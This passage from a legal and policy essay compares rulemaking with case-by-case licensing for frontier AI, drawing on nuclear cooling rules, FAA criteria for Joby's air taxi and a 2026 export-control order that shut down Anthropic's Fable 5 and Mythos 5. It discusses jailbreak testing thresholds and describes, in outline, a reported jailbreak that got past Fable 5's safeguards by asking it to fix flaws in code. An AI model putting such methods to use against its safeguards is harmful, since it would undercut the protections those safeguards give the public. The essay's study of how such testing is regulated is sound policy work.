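| Section 50.46, a more specific rule | Calculated cladding temperature of no more than 2,200°F, and other limits | Only with an exemption |
| Regulatory guide | One way of doing the calculation that NRC staff accept | Any method the applicant can justify |
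| License decision | A finding that this plant's analysis meets the limits, with any conditions | The applicant or an opponent may dispute the facts |

In *Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), the D.C. Circuit considered how the AEC's numerical limits related to its general criterion requiring "abundant" cooling. The petitioners wanted 20 plants to shut down or run at lower power, arguing that a plant could meet the limits and still lack abundant cooling. The court disagreed because the AEC had written the limits to put the general criterion into practice, so a finding that a plant met them was enough. It also noted that the petitioners had taken no part in making either set of criteria.

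An AI agency with a general rule on "adequate safeguards" and a specific 1,000-hour rule would be in the same position. If Developer A passed the specific test, it could rely on that result against an official who thought "adequate" required more. But if 1,000 hours turned out to be too few, the agency probably could not fall back on the general rule and would have to change the number.

### Why the AEC stopped deciding everything case by case

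The AEC began without general design criteria. During the first decade of commercial nuclear power, its staff judged each application individually because the technology was changing so fast that general guidelines seemed pointless, according to *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), a history of nuclear regulation by the NRC's historian.

A licensing decision in December 1964 helped to change that. A three-member licensing board gave a New Jersey utility permission to build the Oyster Creek plant, but withheld final approval until the company supplied more evidence that the plant would be safe at full power. The AEC's own staff appealed, complaining that no applicant had ever had to provide such details at that stage. General Electric, which was building the plant, objected that the board had changed the rules. The commissioners upheld the board in May 1965 but suggested that more detailed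 guidance would prevent such disputes.

By then the staff had drafted 33 criteria, which they later reduced to 27. Some members of the AEC's advisory committee on reactor safety thought the criteria were little more than platitudes. The AEC did not adopt a final set until February 1971, more than six years after the Oyster Creek decision, and it acknowledged that it had still not finished defining some specific requirements, the hardest of which concerned emergency cooling.

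### The cooling dispute leaves the license hearings

In late 1970, researchers in Idaho heated a small simulated core, let its cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency water. About 90 percent of the emergency water flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. The test proved little about real plants, because the simulated core was 9 inches long, against 144 inches in a power reactor, and the equipment had one cooling loop where commercial plants have two to four. But nobody had predicted the result. At about the same time, scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that fuel cladding became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F or 35 minutes at 1,950°F. Manufacturers had claimed it would hold at temperatures up to 2,700°F.

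The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, but the Washington Post reported them in May 1971. In June the AEC issued interim criteria, effective at once, before its own task force had finished studying the problem. The criteria capped the calculated cladding temperature at 2,300°F and the share of cladding that could react with water or steam at 1 percent. Some plants had to cut their power, by an estimated 7 or 8 percent at two Florida reactors. Walker concludes that the AEC hurried mainly for political reasons. It had more than fifty applications under review, several regions were short of electricity, and Congress was about to hold hearings on licensing delays.

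Despite the interim criteria, the licensing board for the Indian Point II plant in New York announced in December 1971 that it did not have enough information to grant a license.

The same questions came up at the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts. The AEC's notice offering a hearing there attracted no press attention. The book chapter *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* says that a campaigner named Ford had to telephone the Boston Globe repeatedly before it printed his letter about the deadline. His group, the Union of Concerned Scientists, and the Sierra Club then raised 31 safety objections. The board rejected 17, the groups dropped three, and the board heard one. The other ten challenged the cooling criteria themselves. Before the board ruled on them, the AEC announced a general rulemaking on cooling, and the board then declined to hear them. An NRC history says that the AEC wanted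 to keep the issue from becoming a major obstacle to licensing individual plants.

Pilgrim received its operating license in September 1972, about 15 months before the AEC finished the rulemaking. The scientists sued and lost in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Atomic Energy Commission* (D.C. Cir. 1974). Judge McGowan, who had written the five-factor test on retroactive orders two years earlier, reasoned that the group had received a hearing in the rulemaking. He also reasoned that if opponents could hold up every license while the AEC reconsidered a criterion, they could impose a moratorium that the AEC had judged unnecessary. He would have taken the case more seriously if the AEC had possessed substantial evidence against its interim criteria, but he found only disagreement among researchers.

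His opinion also shows how to tell a dispute about a plant from a dispute about a rule. In setting its criteria, the AEC had claimed that any plant within the limits is safe and that an approved method of analysis will show whether a plant is within them. An opponent who attacks either of these general claims is disputing the rule, while one who says that Pilgrim was not built to its specifications is disputing a fact about Pilgrim. In Developer B's case, a safety group could argue that B's testers were not independent because they were on B's payroll. But if it argued that 1,000 clean hours do not make a model safe, the agency could send the group to the rulemaking.

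That is efficient, but it let Pilgrim run at full power before anyone had resolved the scientists' objections. The safeguard was that the new rule would also apply to Pilgrim. Existing licensees had six months from January 1974 to show that they complied, and could ask for more time. An AI agency that licensed models under interim criteria would need the same power to apply new rules to licenses it had already granted.

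### A limit that outlasted its method of calculation

The rulemaking hearing took about two years, and the AEC let participants cross-examine witnesses, which notice and comment does not require. The final rule lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F. It also limited oxidation to 17 percent of the cladding's thickness and hydrogen production to 1 percent of the theoretical maximum, and required that the core stay coolable and that heat removal continue over the long term.

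The AEC also wrote the method of calculation into the regulations, in Appendix K. Applicants had to use pessimistic assumptions, such as 20 percent more leftover heat than the engineering standard of the time predicted. This made sense while the AEC knew little, but as researchers learned more, companies still had to submit calculations that everyone knew were unrealistic. In the 1980s NRC staff proposed *Revision of the ECCS Rule*, which would incorporate the research and let companies correct their models without redoing the whole analysis.

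In 1988 the NRC revised the rule to let applicants use a realistic calculation if it accounts for uncertainty and shows a "high level of probability" that the plant will stay within the limits. The following year it stated in a regulatory guide that its staff would accept 95 percent. The NRC thus kept the 2,200°F temperature limit in the rule but moved much of the method into guidance, having fixed both by rule 14 years before the revision.

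The 1,000-hour test is more like Appendix K than the temperature limit, because it is a method of finding out whether a model is safe enough. Under the simple statistical model used earlier, 1,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak give 95 percent confidence that testers would find one less than once every 334 hours on average. The agency could put that rate and the confidence level in a rule and the 1,000 hours in guidance. If new tools let testers find jailbreaks twice as fast, the agency could cut the guidance to 500 hours and keep the same assurance, provided the rule defined the rate for testers using the older tools. The agency would need a way to compare testers using the old and new tools, which nobody has established.

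Even the physical limit had to be reconsidered. In *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria*, proposed in 2014, the NRC explained that research had found new ways for cladding to become brittle. A calculation can also become an end in itself. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS 1974) warned about this soon after the original rule took effect, reminding the AEC's chair that the aim was cooling systems that worked and that the models used to evaluate them were only a means.

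### One answer for every plant

In two cases about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court considered how far an agency may settle an issue for all plants. Every reactor leaves used fuel that must be stored for thousands of years. When the Vermont Yankee plant sought its operating license, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, wanted the licensing board to consider the effects of that waste, but the board refused. In November 1972 the AEC began a rulemaking on the question for all reactors.

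This time the AEC held a two-day hearing and allowed no cross-examination. Much of the evidence on waste came from a 20-page statement by one AEC official. The resulting rule contained a table of figures for the environmental effects of producing fuel and handling waste, to be used in each later license decision. The D.C. Circuit set aside the part on waste in 1976 because it thought the procedure was inadequate. In *Vermont Yankee v. NRDC* (1978), the Supreme Court reversed without dissent because the AEC had done everything the APA required. It sent the case back for judges to decide only whether the record supported the rule.

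In its revised table, the NRC assumed that once waste was buried and sealed, none would escape. The D.C. Circuit struck the table down again, and the Supreme Court again reversed in *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. NRDC* (1983). Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the waste problem did not depend on the particular plant, so deciding it once avoided repetition and kept decisions consistent. The NRC had admitted that the zero-release assumption was uncertain, but judged the uncertainty too small to affect any individual license and offset by deliberately high figures elsewhere in the table. O'Connor added that courts should generally be "at their most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

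An AI agency could rely on these cases if it held a short rulemaking on a question common to all developers, such as how much laboratory help a novice needs to make a dangerous pathogen. It should say what it does not know, as the NRC did. But a mistaken assumption in such a rule would affect every license. The NRC's prediction remains untested after more than 40 years because the United States still has no permanent repository for spent commercial reactor fuel.

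The NRC made a more careful version of this kind of rule in 2026. According to the National Law Review's *NRC's Generic Environmental Impact Statement Streamlines Environmental Review for New Nuclear Projects* (2026), the NRC examined 119 environmental issues. It made general findings on 100, left 17 to be analyzed for each project, and set two aside because the science was uncertain. An applicant may rely on a general finding only if its plant fits the underlying assumptions, such as noise staying below 65 decibels, and there is no significant new information. The same two conditions would suit a general finding about AI models. A developer could cite the finding for a model offered only as a hosted service, but would have to do its own analysis if it planned to publish the weights.

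### Part 53 and reactors that the old rules did not foresee

Most of the older reactor rules assume light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant. An NRC review found that slightly more than half of the general design criteria could apply to other reactor types and that the rest needed to be changed or replaced. In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write a framework that would work for any reactor technology by the end of 2027. According to POWER's *NRC Sets Stage for Advanced Nuclear with New Part 53 Rule* (2024), staff started work in 2020, and the commissioners demanded changes to a draft in March 2024.

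The NRC's commissioners approved the final rule, Part 53, on March 25, 2026, and it took effect on April 29. The rule is optional, so applicants may still use the older routes (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*). Applicants under Part 53 propose their own overall measures of risk and the targets that go with them, and estimates of the probability of accidents are central to the process (Campbell 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*). After more than seven years, the NRC had a general rule that left many of the important numbers to the individual application, which is probably unavoidable when a rule must cover technologies nobody has built yet.

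On July 1, 2026, two months after Part 53 took effect, the NRC proposed a 553-page package that would amend it along with the older rules. The proposal followed President Trump's May 2025 order for a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations. The chairman, Ho Nieh, hoped the commission would review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027 (POWER, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). In October the NRC amended Part 53 so that applicants could use data from reactors that the energy and defense departments had tested (ExecutiveGov, *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*). On November 23, after taking comments on a draft, it added voluntary guidance on how to use that data (The Vanguard USA, *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI*, 2026).

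Nieh's reason for the changes also applies to AI. He said that forcing new technologies into old frameworks requires granting exemptions, which he called inefficient and unpredictable. Developer A would have the same complaint if the agency wrote its rule for chatbots and A then built a system that ran laboratory equipment.

### Special conditions for unusual aircraft

The FAA has detailed standards for ordinary airplanes, helicopters, engines and propellers. When those standards do not adequately cover a novel feature of a design, the agency issues special conditions for that product, which must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the general rules. It normally publishes the special conditions for comment.

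In 2007 the FAA issued special conditions for the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787, because its airliner rules were written for older types of battery. In January 2013 a battery caught fire in a 787 parked in Boston, and nine days later a battery failure forced another to land in Japan. The FAA then grounded American 787s. Boeing had estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours when the two batteries failed. The special conditions had addressed the right hazard, but the tests and estimates Boeing used to meet them were badly wrong. An AI agency could make the same mistake by asking for evidence about jailbreaks and then accepting a developer's calculation of how rarely they would succeed.

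The FAA adds special conditions when its existing standards mostly fit. For an aircraft that fits none of the categories, it can use its "special class" procedure, in which it assembles a complete set of criteria from the applicable parts of existing standards and writes new criteria for whatever they don't cover.

### Joby's air taxi

Joby Aero, a California company, designed an electric air taxi for a pilot and four passengers. Its six propellers tilt so it can take off like a helicopter and cruise like an airplane. Joby applied for FAA approval of the design on November 2, 2018. The agency at first planned to treat such aircraft as small airplanes with special conditions, but in April 2022 it switched to the special class route, according to The Air Current. By then Joby's application had passed its three-year limit, and the FAA extended it.

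The FAA published proposed criteria for Joby's aircraft in November 2022. It extended the comment period by two weeks at the request of European regulators, who wanted to bring their criteria and the FAA's closer together (FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022)). The FAA's final *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) was published on March 8, 2024, more than five years after the application but only 16 months after the proposal, and took effect a month later.

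The 46 commenters included Airbus, a pilots' union, several of Joby's competitors and regulators from Europe, Britain, Canada, Brazil, Japan and China. Their comments changed the criteria considerably. Several wanted a higher safety target, and the FAA created a second, more demanding level of approval for aircraft that can continue to their destination or an alternate after a failure. It dropped a proposed requirement for equipment to deter birds. It also replaced the idea of "loss of thrust", which came from standards that assumed a whole engine would stop. In Joby's aircraft, a computer adjusts six engines together, so a fault might produce too much thrust or leave a propeller pointing the wrong way.

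Many of the published criteria state a required result but not how to demonstrate it. Joby had to get the FAA's agreement on the method through issue papers, which the FAA does not normally publish. The public could therefore comment on the required level of safety but had little influence on the tests.

The FAA's criteria for Joby were a rule of "particular applicability", which the APA's definition allows. An AI agency could do the same by publishing proposed criteria for Developer A's model, taking comments from Developer B and safety groups, and then applying the final criteria to A alone. That would answer much of the complaint in *Brown-Forman* and *NicQuid* that agencies had kept the public out, while still letting the agency fit the test to the product. B would also learn what criteria it might face. Later in 2024, the FAA wrote similar criteria for Archer, one of Joby's competitors,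 and the next year it published general guidance on this kind of aircraft.

Test records raise a secrecy problem that would also apply here, because a precise description of A's safeguards might help an attacker. The agency could publish only the required results, much as the FAA keeps its issue papers private, but commenters would then have less information.

### What carries over to AI, and what does not

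The most obvious difference is how quickly the products are replaced. Pilgrim ran for nearly 47 years after it got its license, so two years of hearings on cooling were short. Joby applied about five months after OpenAI released its first GPT model, and the FAA finished the criteria a year after OpenAI released GPT-4. An AI agency that took as long over one model would finish after the model was off the market. It could reduce this problem by copying a feature of the Joby criteria, which also apply to any model Joby later adds to its approval, as long as they remain appropriate for the changed aircraft. Criteria for A's current model could likewise carry over to its successor, and the agency would need to write new ones only for what had changed, such as the ability to act for days without supervision.

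The FAA's method also depends on existing standards. Its staff could take requirements from those for small airplanes, engines and propellers, and could judge whether a new criterion provided as much safety as the old ones. An AI agency would have no such standards and no accepted level of safety to match, so its first few decisions would be more like the AEC's in the early 1960s than the FAA's in 2024.

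Testing is less mature for AI too, although testers can attack the actual model that a developer plans to release. The AEC could not cause a real accident in every plant, so it had to extrapolate from a 9-inch core. But it knew which accident to plan for, the sudden, complete break of a large pipe, and it required each plant to survive one. AI experts do not agree on a comparable worst case, so it is hard to say how good a model's safeguards must be. The 2,200°F limit has also lasted since 1974 partly because zirconium alloy behaves the same way every year. People who write jailbreaks learn from their failures, so a limit based on today's attackers will become outdated even if the model never changes.

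The practice of running at reduced power also applies only partly to AI. When the AEC doubted a cooling system, it could lower the reactor's power, which was certain to reduce the heat from the core. An AI agency could similarly limit A's model to vetted customers. That would reduce the number of people trying to break the safeguards, but it would not protect against a thief who copied the model.

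All these arrangements need reviewers who can tell a good alternative method from a bad one, and the NRC has been losing them. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the most senior staff were leaving and that "interns and fellows" would replace them. A new AI agency would have to compete for reviewers with the companies it licensed. If it could not hire enough, fixed numbers would be easier to administer than flexible guidance, even where the numbers were crude.

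## Export controls on AI: a general rule and an order to one company

The Commerce Department already runs a licensing system that can cover AI models. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technology require an export license. The department has used that power on AI models twice. In January 2025 BIS published a general rule with a numerical threshold, then dropped it before developers had to comply. In June 2026 the department sent a letter to one company, Anthropic, which shut down two models the same evening.

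### The diffusion rule and its compute threshold

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, came out a week before President Biden left office. Most of it concerned chips, but it also required licenses to export the weights of closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each running at its full speed of about 10^15 operations a second, would need almost four months to do that many. BIS exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open one, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved.

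A developer could work out before training whether its model would exceed the threshold. But the threshold measured only the size of the training run, so a well-guarded model and one with no safeguards would have needed the same license. Better training methods would also have let later developers build more dangerous models with the same number of operations.

The rule also did not restrict ordinary foreign use. Weights leave the country when a developer copies them to a server abroad, but a customer in Toronto who sends questions to a model running in Virginia never receives the weights.

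BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, so it took effect on January 13, 2025. Exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it, and BIS had received 67 comments by mid-May. On May 13, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it. The formal repeal took effect only on November 19, 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains, so the threshold remained in the regulations for 18 months after the announcement.

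### How an is-informed letter works

BIS can also impose a license requirement on one company by sending it an "is-informed" letter, which tells the company that it needs a license to export named items or to deal with named customers. The requirement takes effect immediately, and BIS does not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes these letters as fairly common for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, and often a first step toward a public rule.

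Nvidia's experience shows how that step can work. In August 2022 the company told investors that the government now required a license to sell China its A100 and H100 chips, or any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in computing speed and in how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Competitors could learn from this disclosure what kind of chip worried the government. BIS published a general rule that October. Nvidia received another letter in 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

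### Eighteen days in June

President Trump signed the executive order on voluntary pre-release review on June 2, 2026. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic then gave the government an early look at its new model and worked with officials to reduce the risks.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to The Indian Express, they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, passes sensitive questions about cybersecurity or biology to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic estimated that this would happen in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cybersecurity experts and infrastructure providers.

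At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, Lutnick told the company to obtain an individual license before exporting either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. "Foreign person" covers everyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident, including some of Anthropic's own staff in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

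Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials the following Monday. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which lawyers at Mayer Brown describe on Mondaq. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic announced that the government had approved the model for a set of US organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not address the requirement for Fable 5, which stayed in force until the government lifted the whole directive on June 30.

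### The reasons in public view

Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions in his letter, and the department declined to comment on the letter. Public information about the grounds comes mostly from Anthropic and press reports.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued the same day, Anthropic wrote that it believed the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, but that officials had given it only verbal evidence. According to the company, the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said it had watched a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It also reported that government, outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking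 Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the government's side as given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a company both Anthropic and the government trusted, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the jailbreak. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He also claimed that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

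The two accounts agree that somebody got past a safeguard but differ on how much that person gained. Skilled testers could have settled this by running the same prompts on Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Both sources have a stake, since Anthropic had a product to defend and had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and Sacks was defending the administration he had served. Neither side has published enough evidence for an outsider to tell which account is right.

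Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts. It complained that Commerce had followed no such process. It also argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, no frontier developer could release anything new.

Some observers suspected that a grudge against Anthropic was behind the June 12 order. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Rozenshtein also reported that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. That difference in treatment doesn't prove a bad motive, since the government may have known of a jailbreak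 only in Fable. But because the letter gave no reasons, officials could not use it to rebut the suspicion.

### Whether Commerce had the power

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, in the export control regulations, lets BIS require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers think the reported abilities of the models gave BIS some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but they know of no precedent for using the provision to require a license for every foreign person in the world. That requirement covers people, such as a Canadian programmer in Toronto, with no evident connection to Chinese or Russian military intelligence.

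The second is section 4817 of the 2018 Act, which covers emerging technologies essential to national security. It allows interim controls, such as informing a person that a license is required, on technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process. Congress required that process to include notice and comment. BIS had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, so a challenger could ask when the government had completed the process for Fable 5.

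Either way, the letter could control only exports. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that letting somebody use a model is probably not an export. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is an export only if it "releases" the technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the source code. BIS also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

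Commerce could answer that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review replies that people can also reverse engineer ordinary software, yet the regulations do not treat showing a foreigner the compiled program as an export. Rozenshtein suggests a better theory for the government, that a particular answer may itself be controlled technology if someone needs it to build a cyber weapon. That might justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify blocking every answer, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate out the dangerous ones, which the two sides disputed.

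The letter was easier to justify where it covered employees who worked with the weights themselves. But a control limited to those employees would have left Fable 5 available to the public and might have kept Anthropic's foreign researchers from repairing the safeguards.

### Why the APA gave Anthropic so little help

Congress exempted most export control decisions from the APA. PolicyRisk's *§4821 Administrative Procedure* lists the parts that do not apply: the definitions, the procedures for rulemaking, adjudication and licensing, and the chapter on judicial review. BIS could therefore issue the diffusion rule as an interim final rule without a proposal or a finding of good cause, and it chose to ask for comments. It also did not have to give Anthropic the notice and chance to comply that the APA normally requires before an agency withdraws a license.

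Congress had put a similar exemption in the Export Control Act of 1949. The usual justification is that advance notice would let foreign buyers stock up before a control took effect, and that officials may have to rely on secret intelligence or bargain with allies. The APA's exception for foreign affairs would cover some of these cases, but the government would have to defend its use each time. The justification applies much better to a shipment of chips to China than to a safeguard on a product already available to the American public.

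The exemption has two exceptions, one of which requires Commerce to hold an on-the-record hearing before it imposes a civil penalty. Anthropic had no right to a hearing before the order that caused a worldwide shutdown, but if it had ignored the letter and Commerce had tried to fine it, the company would have received a formal hearing about the violation.

Despite the exemption, a company can still sue on the ground that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the statute. But in *NRC v. Texas* (2025), a dispute over a license to store nuclear waste, the Supreme Court held that when ordinary judicial review is unavailable, a claim that an agency exceeded its statute can succeed only if the agency acted entirely beyond its powers and contrary to a specific prohibition. Anthropic's argument about the meaning of "export" might be right and still fail that test. In an ordinary APA case,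 the letter's failure to state reasons would probably have been enough to defeat it under the 1943 *Chenery* decision.

The first to sue was a customer, Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers. It filed on June 23 because the shutdown had cut off its programmers in Canada. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that Legion asked the court to set the directive aside and planned to seek a preliminary order against its enforcement. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority and that the law protects the free flow of informational materials. Anthropic was not a party and publicly thanked the administration for working toward a solution. Legion dropped its claims after the government withdrew the directive (Sawicki 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), which left all the legal questions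 open.

This exemption would not cover a new AI licensing statute unless Congress wrote it in, so Developer A would have the APA's protections in its license case. But unless Congress also limited BIS, the Commerce Department could still send A a letter the day after the new agency granted its license.

### What another developer could learn from the letter

The letter contained a license requirement and, according to the Bloomberg report, a procedure for applying. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* criticized the government for publishing no criteria. Developer B, planning its own release in July 2026, would have had to guess the criteria from what had happened.

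| Possible criterion | What supports it | Why B could not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| No known jailbreak of any kind | Anthropic's view of what triggered the order | Anthropic thinks no developer can meet it |
| No jailbreak that gives serious help with a cyberattack | Sacks's description of the danger | The two sides disagreed about whether Fable's jailbreak did |
| No more help than public models already give | Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 | The government did not adopt it |
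| Repair or withdraw a model when officials ask | Sacks's complaint that Anthropic refused | It covers any request, justified or not |
| Access only for approved customers | The June 26 exemption for "trusted partners" | The phrase does not tell B which customers would qualify |

The second makes the most sense as policy, but developers probably took the fourth most seriously. On June 26, the day of the second letter, another developer announced that it had shown its new models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a short-term step while the administration worked out a repeatable process. The announcement did not mention a license. HSF Kramer asks how voluntary the review under the June 2 order can be after what happened to Anthropic.

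The episode also shows a limit of the 1,000-hour test. Suppose independent testers had done 3,000 of the hours that Anthropic reported. Under the simple statistical model used earlier, 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak would give 95 percent confidence that testers would find one less than once every 1,000 hours, a far stronger result than the hypothetical agency would require. The government acted anyway, apparently because of a narrower jailbreak. If the AI agency cares about narrow jailbreaks that help with a particular weapon, it needs a separate criterion for them, because a model could pass a test for universal jailbreaks and still be vulnerable to narrow ones.

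A letter to one company can contain a usable criterion, as the 2022 letter to Nvidia did. Commerce could have specified the kind of cyber task that worried it and how much help with that task it would not accept. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that once officials know which technical parameters concern them, BIS could publish those parameters in a holding category that the regulations already provide for newly controlled items. Other developers could then have tested their own models against the same limits, and BIS would not have had to disclose the jailbreak.

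### The November 2026 rule

The rule that repealed the diffusion rule in November 2026 also covers remote access, but to chips rather than models. It requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million points on BIS's scale of chip performance, or roughly 760 H100 chips. BIS (2026) said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

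BIS again used an interim final rule, with comments open until January 19, 2027, and kept the power to impose the same requirement on a particular company by informing it. But it attached the requirement to the export of the chips, which plainly cross a border, so it did not need to call remote use an export. That choice suggests, but does not prove, that the government's lawyers doubted the theory behind the Anthropic letter.

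The November rule also deleted the control on model weights, including the 10^26 threshold, the only number BIS had ever published for when model weights need a license. The June letter did not set a new threshold. Chip exporters can now look up a number to learn when their sales need a license, but frontier developers have no equivalent for model weights.

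## The arguments for each method and ways to combine them

An agency that licensed frontier AI could write a better rule than the diffusion rule and a better order than the Anthropic letter. Outside the Fifth and Sixth Circuits, courts would mostly let the agency choose between rulemaking and case-by-case decisions, so it would need policy reasons for its choice.

Legal scholars have argued about those reasons since at least the 1950s. David Shapiro's *The Choice of Rulemaking or Adjudication in the Development of Administrative Policy* (1965), one of the best-known treatments, argued that agencies should make more of their policy by rule. Deacon (2024), in *Chenery II Revisited*, counts Shapiro among the writers who thought rules made for better government but mostly accepted that agencies were legally free to choose. Deacon also finds it plausible that rules are often the better tool, but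 he thinks no court should set aside an order because the agency should have made a rule, unless the agency's own statute requires one.

Deacon argues, in part, that agencies can't avoid making policy in individual decisions. An agency must give reasons for each decision and treat similar cases alike. Once it explains to Developer A why 600 hours of testing were too few, the same reasons will apply to Developer B if B's model is similar. A rule can therefore reduce the amount of policy the agency makes in its license orders, but can't eliminate it.

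### Learning from the first applicants

The main argument for starting with individual decisions is that a new agency doesn't know which tests predict a safe release. It would learn from each application and could correct a mistake in the next order without a rulemaking.

Jonas Schuett and co-authors recommend in *From Principles to Rules* (2024) that regulators begin with broad principles, closely supervise how developers meet them, and write more specific rules as they learn. They assume that the risks are poorly understood, that many safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices. They would also decide separately, for each of nine safety practices, how specific a requirement should be and who should specify it. Their advice concerns how precise requirements should be, not which procedure an agency should use to set them, since an agency can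 take public comments on a vague principle or announce an exact number in an order. But an agency that adopted only principles would end up settling most of the details in individual cases.

One objection to setting criteria case by case is that a licensing agency for frontier AI would have very few cases to learn from. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement released by Obernolte's office that the House bill covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models.

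An agency that announced a 1,000-hour requirement in its first case would mostly be guessing, and it would learn slowly from later cases. Suppose testers find a universal jailbreak in the first applicant's model after 350 hours. Under the simple statistical model used earlier, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average time to find one would run from about 95 hours to nearly 14,000. The staff's four trials, which averaged 675 hours, would narrow the range to between about 310 and 2,480 hours, assuming the four models were equally weak.

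The first case could fix the kind of test as well as the number. Suppose A offers its model only through its own servers, so the staff measure safety in hours of prompting. B plans to publish its model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so hours of prompting would reveal little about B's risks. But by then the agency would have hired testers, designed forms and written an order around A's product.

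A would have a reason to encourage this. If it had already completed 3,000 clean hours, it could readily accept a 3,000-hour requirement, knowing that B would have to spend several more weeks on tests. Nobody in A's case would have to represent B's interests.

Supporters of individual decisions can answer that a careful agency would write narrow orders. The agency could explain that it counted prompting hours because A keeps its weights private, and that it would use a different test for published weights. Even a bad guess in an order does limited damage, because B can challenge it in its own case.

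That reply works if the agency has the discipline to write such orders. But an agency can also learn without deciding license cases. Its staff can run their own tests, as they would before proposing a rule, and Congress could require every developer to report its test results from the day the statute takes effect. Case-by-case decisions would then have an advantage mainly in the first year or two, and later for features nobody had yet tested.

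### Outsiders and competitors

Shapiro emphasized that rulemaking lets everyone with an interest take part in the discussion. He also thought it treated companies more evenly, because an order can restrain one company while its rivals carry on as before. Antonin Scalia, then a law professor, described two more advantages in his 1981 magazine essay *Back to Basics*. An agency that makes rules can address a problem without waiting for a case to raise it, and it can settle several related issues together. Scalia then questioned how much those advantages were worth.

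The 1,000-hour test depends on several related questions, such as who counts as an independent tester. If the agency answered them one at a time, as applicants raised them, the answers might be inconsistent.

Comments can change an agency's criteria, as they did for Joby's air taxi, but they may be worth less when only developers have the evidence. A private citizen can't test an unreleased model, and B would comment in its own interest. An agency can also invite outsiders into an individual case, as the Labor Board has often done by asking for briefs before it reconsiders a precedent. But it can choose not to, whereas in a rulemaking it must take comments and can lose in court if it ignores an important one.

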